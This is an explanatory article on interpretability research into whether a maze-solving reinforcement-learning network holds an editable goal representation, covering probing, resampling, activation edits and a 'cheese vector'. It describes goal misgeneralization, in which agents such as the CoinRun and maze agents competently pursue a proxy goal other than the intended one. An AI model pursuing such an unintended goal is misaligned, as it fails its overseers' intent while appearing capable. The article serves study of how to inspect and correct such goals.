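# Redirectable goal representations in reinforcement learning agents trained on one fixed reward

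## What would a redirectable goal be in an agent trained on one reward?

A redirectable goal representation is a group of signals inside a trained agent that researchers can alter, without changing the rest of the agent, to make it head for a different place or pursue a different thing. An early example comes from a neural network that steers a mouse through cartoon mazes to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed one number inside this network while it ran, and the mouse often walked to the region of the maze that corresponded to the edit. Training had rewarded the network only for reaching the cheese, and nobody had designed a place in it for specifying a goal, so it is unclear what the edit changed, and it may not be a goal.

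### One reward, many targets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and its environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. This repeats until the episode, such as one maze, ends. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's task as maximising the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount. A reward r that arrives k steps from now then counts as γᵏr, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so the agent gains more by taking a shorter route to the same reward.

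The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network, called a policy network. It takes an observation, such as a picture of the maze, and returns a probability for each available action, such as a step up, down, left or right.

Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes from each observation, so they differ from one picture of the maze to the next. In a plain layer, the new activations are h′ = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are weights, h holds the activations of the layer below, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Networks that process pictures mostly use convolutional layers, which slide the same small set of weights over the whole image and so produce activations in grids called channels. Each cell in a channel corresponds roughly to a place in the picture,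 so a channel can serve as a map, with a high value where the cheese is and low values elsewhere.

A fixed reward is a rule for scoring outcomes that stays the same throughout training, but it need not single out one place. The mouse gets +10 for reaching the cheese, and software can generate a new maze and move the cheese every episode without changing that rule. Formally, the reward is a function R(s) of the state s, which includes the cheese's position. To do well across many such mazes, a network has to extract the cheese's position from the image and use it to choose moves, so it must carry some internal trace of that position. Nothing guarantees that this trace is compact, or separate enough from everything else in the network for a researcher to isolate it.

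In goal-conditioned training, by contrast, each goal has its own reward function. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes sampling a goal g at the start of every episode and giving it to the policy at every step alongside the state. Murphy writes such a policy as π(a|s, g), the probability of action a given state s and goal g. Supplying another g redirects this agent, because the designers built the input for that purpose and the agent practised using it in training. The mouse's policy, π(a|s), has no goal input. If an edit to its activations redirects it, then training has produced something that functions as g even though the designers didn't build it in.

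### Where a goal would sit

There is a kind of agent in which the goal is separate by construction. Daw, a neuroscientist, sets out the contrast in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*. The value of taking action a in state s, and following policy π afterwards, is

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Q(s′, π(s′)),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads there. For a maze, T amounts to the layout of the walls, and R to which squares are worth reaching. A model-based agent holds T and R apart and computes Q from them when it has to choose. Change R, and its choices adjust while its knowledge of the walls stays as it was. A model-free agent learns Q or the policy directly from experience of reward. Walls and cheese have by then merged into a single number for each action, and the agent holds no R for anyone to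 change.

Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting towards a goal or out of habit. After a rat learns to press a lever for cheese, the experimenters make the cheese undesirable, for instance by feeding the rat until it is no longer hungry. If the rat stops pressing, its behaviour depended on the value of the outcome. Overtrained rats sometimes keep pressing out of habit. Abel and Ho (2026) build their account of goals around the same idea in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. In their view, a goal guides behaviour rationally and combines with what the agent knows about the world, so that new knowledge or a new goal changes the agent's behaviour appropriately.

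Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the maze network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a model-free method. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, not what a deep network computes between the picture and the move, so the network could still contain a goal that could be swapped, although Daw's description of model-free agents suggests it would not. A list of stimulus-response habits would be of little use in a maze the agent has never seen, so a network that copes with new mazes must derive its moves from the walls and the cheese in front of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it keeps the walls and the cheese separate when it does this. Flexible behaviour alone won't settle the question, since Daw cautions that a behaviour, such as taking a novel route, is distinct from the associations that produce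 it.

### Goals that training did not intend

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, states that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. This fairly describes what the trainers ask for, but it doesn't reliably predict what the trained agent will pursue in a new environment. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often.

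They named this failure goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent still competently pursues a goal, but one that merely coincided with the reward during training. Formally, the agent earns little of the intended reward R, and its path is more probable if it is optimising some reward than if it is an unoptimised mechanism. The reward R′ that best fits the path is the agent's "behavioral objective". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new setting.

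Both definitions concern behaviour. R′ summarises what the agent appears to optimise, and Langosco and colleagues concede that several summaries may fit. For example, the CoinRun agent might be heading right or heading for a tall wall that faces left. Neither definition requires the network to contain a component that holds R′.

Whether an agent has a separable goal component matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a faulty internal model of reward. Improving its model of how the world works could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Fixing the problem requires changing the goal itself. If the goal is a separable part, people can inspect it before they deploy the system and replace it without discarding the system's knowledge. If the system has only a collection of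 dispositions that looks like goal-seeking from outside, there may be no distinct goal to replace.

### Three kinds of swap

Suppose the mouse is in the lower left of a maze, the cheese is in the upper right, and someone edits the network's activations. What might count as a new goal?

A *location swap* makes the mouse head for a different place, such as a square in the lower right, as if the cheese were there. A *type swap* makes it seek a different kind of object. If the maze also contains a key, the mouse goes to the key, wherever it is, instead of the cheese. An *objective swap* changes what counts as success. For example, the mouse might use its skill at navigating mazes to get farther from the cheese.

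These swaps require very different changes to the agent's scoring rule. After a location swap, the rule may still be "be where the cheese is", with a different square filling the role, so one can dispute whether the edit changed a goal at all or only a belief about the cheese. A type swap requires the rule to refer to something else. An objective swap requires a rule that ranks outcomes differently. Changing the numbers alone isn't enough because, as Abel and Ho note, the numbers in a reward function have meaning only through the preferences they express. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

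A single run may not show whether an edit swapped the goal's location or its type. If the edited mouse walks to the lower right and the key happens to be there, either swap would explain it. Distinguishing them requires moving the key and running the edited network again. It is also easy to mistake ignoring the cheese for avoiding it. Mini and colleagues found an edit that often makes the mouse ignore the cheese, but such a mouse may still walk into it by accident, whereas avoiding the cheese would require using its position at every step.

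A network may also not sort objects into the same types as its trainers do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. An experimenter trying to swap "line" for "gem" in that network would be looking for a distinction it may not make.

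Finally, a preference between routes falls under none of the three headings. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) trains a small network only to reach a goal square with two routes to it, then edits the network's activations to favour one route without changing the destination.

### What an experiment inside the network can establish

The easiest way to check a claim that a certain channel holds the mouse's goal is with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a chosen feature, such as the cheese's position, from the activations. If the probe succeeds on mazes it wasn't trained on, the feature can be decoded from that layer.

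This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The cheese is visible in the picture, and *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains all the activations that follow. A probe may therefore recover only what could be computed from the pixels, so a probe fitted to the pixels is a sensible control. The network may also carry the information without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a study of sentence representations, found that networks can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when their task doesn't require them. Training does little to remove information that does no harm.

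*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The bottom rung covers association (does A go with B?), the middle rung covers intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top rung covers what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. A probe provides evidence of association, but a claim that some channel directs the mouse needs an intervention.

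Ablation is the crudest intervention. The experimenter replaces some activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and observes how the agent's behavior changes. If the mouse starts to wander, the network relied on something in those activations, but it is unclear what, since the same activations may encode facts about the walls as well as the cheese. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) is more selective. It removes one chosen property from the representation and then measures how much performance on the main task suffers.

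Resampling, which replaces some activations with those recorded on another input, is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablation disturbs everything the activations carry, from the language of the sentence to the landmark. Activations copied from a run on "The Louvre is in" change the landmark and hold the rest constant. For the mouse, the activations would come from a run in the same maze with the cheese moved. If the mouse then goes to the cheese's position in that run, the copied activations carry the position of the cheese and the network acts on it. As a control, the activations can come from a maze with different walls and the cheese in its original place, which should leave the mouse's route unchanged.

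Ablation and resampling can give opposite results for the same channel. Suppose that two channels carry the cheese's position and either is enough to guide the mouse. Ablating one does nothing, because the other still carries the position, but pasting new contents into one may well redirect the mouse. Heimersheim and Nanda report that such backup is common enough in language models that researchers should watch for it, though it is usually partial. In one study, the backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version for a simplified model. Without further assumptions, how far a component suffices to produce a behaviour doesn't limit how far the behaviour needs that component, or vice versa. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that the channel is unrelated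 to the goal.

In an activation edit, the experimenter chooses the new values instead of copying them wholesale. The network runs as usual up to some layer, a function g changes the activations h into g(h), and the remaining layers run with their weights unchanged. The experimenter may write a number by hand into one cell of a channel, or take the difference between the activations of two runs, called a steering vector, and add it to later runs or subtract it from them. Activation edits give the most direct evidence of control. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, however, a successful edit shows only that intervening at this point changes behaviour under the conditions tested, not that the edited signal is the only mechanism or that the effect will hold in unfamiliar mazes. Values written by hand may also put the network into a state that no real maze would produce.

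### Four tests

An edit to the mouse's network would amount to redirecting a goal, in the full sense, if it passed four tests:

1. The edit changes the destination.
2. The agent's navigation skill survives the edit.
3. The edit works for arbitrary targets.
4. The edit needs no retraining.

Showing that an edit changed the mouse's destination requires comparing how often the edited and unedited mouse reach the chosen square, because even an unedited mouse passes through many squares on its way to the usual place. Langosco and colleagues had the same problem in CoinRun, where an agent that couldn't see the coin would still sometimes hit it, so they worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin.

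Because the agent's skill must survive the edit, simply biasing the mouse's movements is not enough. Raising the probability of "left" at every step will change where the mouse ends up, but it will also drive the mouse into walls. Abel and Ho use an example with two rats to show how altering actions differs from altering goals. One rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one, the other wants the large cheese and a small pink one, and each takes a detour to collect its small piece. Averaging their routes may produce a path that runs straight to the large cheese and misses both small ones. If the goals are combined before planning, the rat collects all three. An edit to a goal should likewise change the whole route to suit the new target.

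Arbitrary targets matter because a switch between two destinations the agent already favours could satisfy the first two tests without any general slot for a goal. An agent can meet this requirement partially. Mini and colleagues could send their mouse to some squares but not others, which goes beyond a two-way switch but falls short of free choice. The requirement is harder to meet for type swaps, because arbitrary targets would include kinds of object the agent never had reason to seek.

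Retraining is banned because it can create what the experimenter hoped to find. If the mouse seeks keys after another million steps of practice with keys, that shows only that the network can learn to seek them. But activation edits can also involve fitting. Somebody has to choose the size of an edit, usually by trying several, and *Policy Gradient Steering* fits its edit with one gradient update, the same kind of calculation that ordinary training uses. The fine-tuning it is meant as an alternative to takes three updates. The weights stay fixed, so this still counts as an activation edit. However, the more the new behaviour depends on the fitting, the less the edit shows about what was in the network beforehand.

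## How does a maze-solving network represent where its goal is?

The network that steers the mouse has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues trained it to study goal misgeneralization. Mini and colleagues later examined it without training it further. They chose it because it sometimes pursues the wrong goal, and because it is easy to see where an agent in a maze is heading.

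### The network and its training

The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with software-generated levels. Each maze sits on a 25 × 25 grid, and walls fill the space around the smaller ones. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two open squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese appeared on a random open square within the 5 × 5 region at the top right, and the episode ended when the mouse reached it. Training ran for 200 million steps across 100,000 mazes. At test time, the cheese could appear anywhere.

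At every step the network receives a 64 × 64 colour picture of the whole maze. It has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current picture, and it must compute any signal for the cheese's position again at each step. Researchers can therefore record everything that affects a move by running the network on a single picture.

### Cheese or corner

In the test mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be. In one maze, it heads for the corner when it is only three squares from the cheese. Occasionally it settles somewhere else. Mini and colleagues at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but they came to think that the network's tendencies were more varied than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner".

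This failure differs somewhat from the one in CoinRun, where running to the end of the level always reached the coin, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other. In the maze, a mouse that always walked to the corner would often have missed the cheese, which could be on any open square of the 5 × 5 region. A commenter on the original post by Mini and colleagues argues from this that the network can't have learned any single goal that fits its training, and must have learned several. That conclusion seems premature, because a rule such as "walk towards the corner, and turn off for the cheese when it is close" would have earned the full reward in training. Whether that rule amounts to one goal or two is partly a matter of description. Either way, the mouse's choice in a test maze should depend on where the cheese is.

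Mini and colleagues checked this at decision squares, their term for the point where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. Some mazes don't have one because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so one can't tell from the mouse's route which of the two attracted it. The team ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with cheese in the old 5 × 5 region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time.

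They then tried to do better with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(mouse reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃.

Here the x's are features of the maze and the b's are coefficients fitted to the data. With three distances as features, the regression correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of held-out mazes, which removes more than a third of the errors.

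| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients, because many of the eleven features they started with rise and fall together, which can even cause a regression to give a feature the wrong sign. An earlier version of the analysis had a fourth feature with a puzzling positive coefficient, which they later attributed to a statistical artefact. The three features in the table kept their signs when the team repeated the regression on 2,000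 random splits of the data.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one maze, the mouse detours four squares to collect cheese near the corner. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't detour even two.

The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is odd, because only the number of steps affects the discounted reward, and cheese two squares away behind a wall may take twenty steps to reach. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds a version of this task in new code, describes the optimal policy as following a shortest path to the cheese. An optimal mouse would go to the cheese however far away it was, since nothing else in the maze earns any reward. Discounting would hardly deter it, because with the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a reward of 10 is still worth 9.8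 at a distance of twenty steps. An agent that also valued the corner might sensibly weigh the number of steps to each. But it would have no reason to care about straight-line distance, because it sees the whole maze at once and doesn't have to search for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. This may be partly because convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring cells even when a wall separates them, so cheese just behind a wall could strongly influence the computation around the mouse. The evidence that visual closeness matters is mixed. Removing this feature reduces accuracy about as much as removing the number of steps, but in a second set of 10,000 mazes it did not help in some regressions, and its coefficient fell to zero in several sister networks trained with other cheese regions. Mini and colleagues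 are more confident about the number of steps. They also directly compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances, and the mouse was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the path to it was longer.

### Channels that follow the cheese

If the mouse's choices depend on where the cheese is, the network must represent the cheese's position somewhere. Mini and colleagues looked for this representation in a layer with 128 channels, about halfway through the network. There, the picture has been reduced to 16 × 16 grids, one per channel, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Each grid cell covers roughly one and a half maze squares in each direction.

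The team first compared the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Team member Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that differed and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese to the left, the positive patch moved left too. Grietzer also set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. Mini and colleagues report that this slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's pursuit of the cheese and had no other visible effect. The team then inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that follow the cheese.

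This alone doesn't show that the network uses them. The cheese is the only yellow object in the picture, so any channel that responds to yellow would follow it.

Choosing channels by eye can also miss some, because several channels may jointly encode the cheese's position without any one of them looking like a map of it. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found something like this in a maze network from the same source. They saw no channel in its first layer that responded specifically to the cheese, but when they grouped the cells by their values across all the channels, some of the groups corresponded to the cheese. At the layer that contains channel 55, the same technique produced noisy groups that they couldn't interpret, so their study neither confirms nor undermines the finding of eleven cheese-tracking channels.

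### Copying activations from another maze

To find out whether the network uses these channels, and for what, Mini and colleagues proposed a strict hypothesis: the eleven channels depend only on the position of the cheese, and affect the mouse's moves only by conveying it. They tested this by resampling. For a given maze, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Generate a second maze with different walls but with the cheese in the same place.
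2. Run the network on the second maze and record the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the original maze as far as the same layer, then overwrite the eleven channels with the recorded values. The other 117 channels keep the values they had.
4. Let the network finish its computation, and compare the resulting action probabilities with those of an ordinary run.
5. Repeat the procedure with a second maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

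On the strict hypothesis, the mouse's behaviour should change only when the cheese in the second maze is somewhere else.

Mini and colleagues found that, across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese in the second maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Both kinds of resampling replace the same 2,816 activations with values from a maze with unrelated walls, so they should disrupt the network to a similar degree in other respects. The difference is therefore good evidence that the network acts on the cheese position that these channels encode.

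The 11% counts against the strict hypothesis, though, because it should be close to zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something else, perhaps the layout of the walls.

The 40% figure may understate how much the signal directs the mouse. The new position of the cheese will sometimes call for the same move as the old one, and a mouse that was already ignoring the cheese may go on ignoring it. The remaining channels may also still carry the true position.

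The mouse seems less likely to follow the copied signal when it represents cheese far from the top-right corner. The mouse tended to go to the cheese's position in the source maze when that position was near the top right, but when it was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead, much as it often does when real cheese is far from the corner.

### A weaker result over the whole maze

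A second test applied the same idea to every open square in 30 mazes, not just to decision squares. It follows the causal scrubbing method, which randomises everything that should not matter if a hypothesis is true and checks that behaviour stays the same. This time, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the network's action probabilities. As a control, they also resampled eleven channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer.

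| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The change is about 43% larger for the cheese-tracking channels when the position of the cheese is random, but the position makes little difference for the control channels. This is what one would expect if the eleven channels convey where the cheese is and most others don't.

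But the figure of 0.88% fits poorly with the strict hypothesis, which is that only the position of the cheese affects these channels. Replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese in the same place disturbs the network more than replacing activations in channels the hypothesis doesn't cover. In the original post, Mini and colleagues report that Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, found the numbers somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

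They give two reasons not to abandon it. First, they probably selected channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, so any disturbance to them would have a larger effect. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, whereas both figures were 0.06% for channel 52, which they picked at random. Second, the average doesn't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones.

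The second point has some force in these mazes. Because they have no loops, moving the target changes the mouse's correct next step only at squares on the path between the old position and the new one. Averaging over every open square therefore dilutes the effect, which may explain why the overall change is around 1% even though the preferred action differs at 40% of decision squares. Dilution doesn't explain why activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place have as much effect as they do. The results support a weaker claim than the original hypothesis, which is that the eleven channels carry the position of the cheese along with something else, and that the network uses the position.

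The 2023 experiments still seem to be the only evidence for this claim. Later work has mostly studied the mouse's behaviour. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) trains agents in the same maze game, with cheese regions of various sizes, to correct the misgeneralization. Trim and Grayston looked inside such a network, but they didn't repeat the resampling.

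### Redundant signals and the pull of the corner

Many channels carry much the same information about the cheese, which would explain why setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of it. But the channels may not be interchangeable. Mini and colleagues found signs that the later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently, and one suggestion in the discussion of their post was that each channel triggers the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. The cheese also affects the mouse through routes other than the eleven channels, since moving the real cheese redirects the mouse more effectively than editing all eleven does.

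The network is attracted to the corner even when there is no cheese. When Trim and Grayston removed the cheese from a maze, the network gave moving up a probability of more than 80%. To check whether this was just a habit of going up, they built a maze in which moving left led towards the corner and moving up did not. The network chose left with a probability of 96%. They also tested whether it was heading for the corner only as a way to reach distant cheese. But with the mouse already in the corner and a straightforward path to the cheese on its left, the probability of moving left was below 10%. Each test used a single maze, so the tests illustrate the attraction to the corner but don't measure how general it is.

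Mini and colleagues didn't identify channels that represent the corner the way the eleven channels represent the cheese. A July 2023 follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for the source of the mouse's mistakes in the last convolutional layer, where many channels seem to represent a direction to move. High values in channel 121, for instance, are associated with moving up. When the cheese was in the region used in training and the channel was high, the path to the cheese almost always led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of a sample of mazes where the channel was high. But it usually failed to find the cheese, because the channel was often indicating the way to the corner.

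Channel 121 helps cause these mistakes. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, altering the channel raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The follow-up proposes that many components each add weight to a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the larger total determines the move. If this is right, the network has a distinct signal for the cheese's position halfway through its layers, but by the last convolutional layer the cheese and the corner influence the mouse through the same channels.

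## How far can the maze-solver be redirected by editing its activations?

Researchers copied activations between mazes and found that the network uses the cheese position in the eleven channels. But copied activations also contain other information about the maze they came from, so Mini and colleagues ran a cleaner test by writing a target position into the channels by hand. If a high value in one of these channels draws the mouse to a place, the mouse should walk to the target even when there is no cheese there.

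### Changing one activation

The simplest edit affects only channel 55, which normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese. Mini and colleagues set one of its 256 cells to +5.5, left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone, and let the remaining layers compute the action probabilities. They repeated the edit at every step because the network has no memory between steps. They did not change the input image, which still showed the real cheese.

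Each cell in the channel corresponds to a place in the maze. The game grid is 25 squares on a side and the channel is 16 cells on a side, so one cell spans 25/16, or about 1.56, squares. For example, the centre of the cell in column 11 and row 4, counting from the top left, is 10.5 cells from the left edge and 3.5 from the top. Multiplying by 25/16 gives 16.4 and 5.5 squares, which is a point in column 17 and row 6 of the game grid. With 256 cells for 625 squares, the edit can't single out every square, and it may land partly on a wall. In a small maze, the count still starts at the edge of the full grid and includes the walls that fill the space around the maze.

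The mouse often walked to the region around the chosen point and ignored the real cheese. It did so reliably when the target was towards the upper right, and less reliably elsewhere. When Mini and colleagues applied the same few edits to more than a dozen other mazes of the same size, the mouse's most probable path did not change in some of them. Where the edit failed, the mouse typically went to the top-right corner, as it often does when real cheese is far from that corner.

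A high value in channel 88 has much the same effect as one in channel 55, but channel 42 influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues say they don't know how to use channel 42 reliably. They also replaced all of channel 55 with a flat, slightly negative background and a single high cell. This redirected the mouse about as well as changing one cell, although the real cheese attracted it slightly less, presumably because the replacement erased the channel's own mark for the cheese. The redirection therefore seems to depend mostly on the high cell rather than on the detailed pattern around it.

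The value of +5.5 is about nine times what the channel normally reaches. Mini and colleagues chose it by trying a range of values in one maze. A value this large may be necessary because ten other channels still mark the real cheese, and the edit has to outweigh them. But it also gives the later layers an input they would never get from a real maze. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of a related game, raises the same concern about its own edits to single cells, most of which needed values well outside the normal range. Such an edit shows that the network's weights can turn a high value into a destination, but it is weaker evidence about how the network ordinarily chooses one.

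### Measuring the effect

Watching the mouse in a few mazes doesn't establish how often an edit works. Mini and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each square, which they call the normalized path probability. If the shortest path from the start to the target has t steps, and pᵢ is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move at step i, the score is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

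The product inside the brackets is the probability that the mouse reaches the target without a wrong move or pause. It shrinks as the path gets longer, even if the mouse is equally reliable at every step. Taking the t-th root corrects for this and gives the geometric mean of the step probabilities. A mouse that chose among its five actions (the four directions and doing nothing) with equal probability would score 0.2 for every target at least one step away.

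The team calculated scores in 100 mazes, using every open square in turn as the target. They removed the cheese to reduce variance, except in a comparison where they put cheese on the target square and left the network unedited. They published averages for two of the edits on 13 × 13 mazes.

| Condition | Value written into each channel | Average score, 13 × 13 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | None | No average published |
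| Channel 55 edited | +5.5 | 0.647 |
| All eleven channels edited | +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese on the target | None | No average published |

The published results for the unedited network and the real cheese are maps that colour each square by its score. Overall, scores in these maps are lowest for the unedited network, followed by the channel 55 edit, the eleven-channel edit and the real cheese. Squares on the way to the corner will score well with no edit, so without an average for the unedited network one can't tell how much of the 0.647 is due to the edit.

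An average score of 0.647 doesn't mean that the mouse reaches its target 64.7% of the time. If the mouse had a probability of exactly 0.647 of moving correctly at each of ten steps, its chance of walking the whole path directly would be 0.647¹⁰, or 1.3%. At 0.695 per step, the chance would be 2.6%, so the small improvement in score from editing all eleven channels would double the chance of a direct walk.

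These percentages only illustrate the scale, because the published figures are averages over squares rather than constant probabilities per step. If every target were ten steps away, and half had a score of 0.95 and the other half 0.344, the average would again be 0.647. But the mouse would walk directly to a target in the first half about 60% of the time and almost never to one in the second, so its overall success rate would be about 30%. The maps suggest that the scores vary widely between squares.

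The score can also be high when the mouse almost always takes a wrong turn at one fork. If the mouse has a 99% chance of moving correctly at nine steps and a 1% chance at a single fork, its score is 0.625, although it will walk directly to the target less than once in a hundred attempts. The score ignores indirect routes, but a mouse that pauses or takes a step back may still arrive. A mouse that runs through the target square on its way to the corner also counts as having reached it, because the score doesn't require the mouse to stop there.

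Editing more channels redirects the maze-solver more effectively, and the size of the total change to the layer doesn't seem to explain why. The eleven edited values have a combined Euclidean length of √11, or 3.3, compared with 5.5 for the single value in channel 55. Mini and colleagues also edited a subset of seven channels, with +2.3 in each, and found that spreading an edit over more channels raised the scores even though the value in each channel was smaller. This fits the evidence that the cheese signal is redundant, since editing all eleven channels avoids the conflict between an edited channel 55 and ten unedited channels.

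### Why distant squares are harder to reach

The score falls sharply as the target gets farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, it drops from roughly 0.9 for squares on the route to below 0.3 for those about 25 steps away. The averages for the longest distances are less certain because only large mazes contain squares that far from the route.

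The layout of the mazes helps explain this. They have no loops, so the path to any square off the route to the corner follows that route for some distance and then leaves it once. Until the path leaves the route, every correct step also brings the mouse closer to the corner, so the network's attraction to the corner helps. After that, every correct step takes the mouse farther from the corner, and the same attraction works against the edit. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* proposes that the mouse makes the move with the larger total weight. If so, the edit adds weight to its target without removing any from the corner.

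Training probably contributes as well, because it never rewarded the network for acting on a cheese signal from outside the top-right region. Convolutional layers use the same weights across the whole picture, which may be why channel 55 marks cheese in places where cheese never appeared during training. But the network's final layers have separate weights for different positions and may not have learned to respond to the signal everywhere. If so, a target in the lower right is hard to reach for the same reason that real cheese there often fails to attract the mouse.

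Distance from the route also affects the unedited mouse, so Mini and colleagues divided the score after the edit by the score before it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so on average the edit improved the mouse's chances of reaching even remote squares. The edit therefore has some effect throughout the maze, not only near the corner, but at remote squares the effect is often too small to change where the mouse ends up.

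The findings on maze size seem to conflict, but they could both be true. In their first post, Mini and colleagues suggested that larger mazes allow more redirection, and Turner noted that the mouse tends to be harder to redirect in small ones. Later measurements found that the average score falls as mazes grow. The early impressions concerned how visibly the edit altered the mouse's behaviour. The average score can be high in small mazes even if the edit changes little, because few squares are far from the route to the corner.

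### Why real cheese works better than an edit

Mini and colleagues infer from the higher scores for real cheese that the network also seeks cheese through mechanisms outside the eleven channels. That is likely, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it. Everything the later layers compute depends on the 128 channels at this point in the network, so real cheese must change those channels in some way that the edit doesn't reproduce. Part of the difference may well be in the 117 channels that the team didn't edit. But the edit also poorly imitates the effect of real cheese on the eleven channels, because real cheese can change several neighbouring cells, by different amounts in different channels, whereas the edit writes the same value into one cell of each. A more faithful copy of the natural pattern might close some of the gap without involving any other channel.

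The comparison may also make the edits look more effective than they would be in an ordinary maze, because the team removed the cheese before measuring them. With the cheese present, the unedited parts of the layer would still encode its position, and the edit would have to overcome their influence. The published averages don't show how much this matters.

### Subtracting the cheese

Another method changes the whole layer at once and doesn't require anyone to choose a channel. Mini and colleagues ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse at the start in both. Writing h for the layer's 32,768 activations, the cheese vector is

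v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese).

The researchers replaced the activations h with h + αv at every later step, so an α of −1 subtracts the vector v and an α of +1 adds it.

At the start square, subtracting the vector must work, because it leaves exactly the activations the network would have in the same maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change, and the vector may no longer match the effect of the cheese. The team did not recompute the vector, so any effect farther into the maze is a finding about the network, since the subtraction does not guarantee it.

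Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse mostly headed for the top-right corner instead. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector doesn't work simply by disrupting the network.

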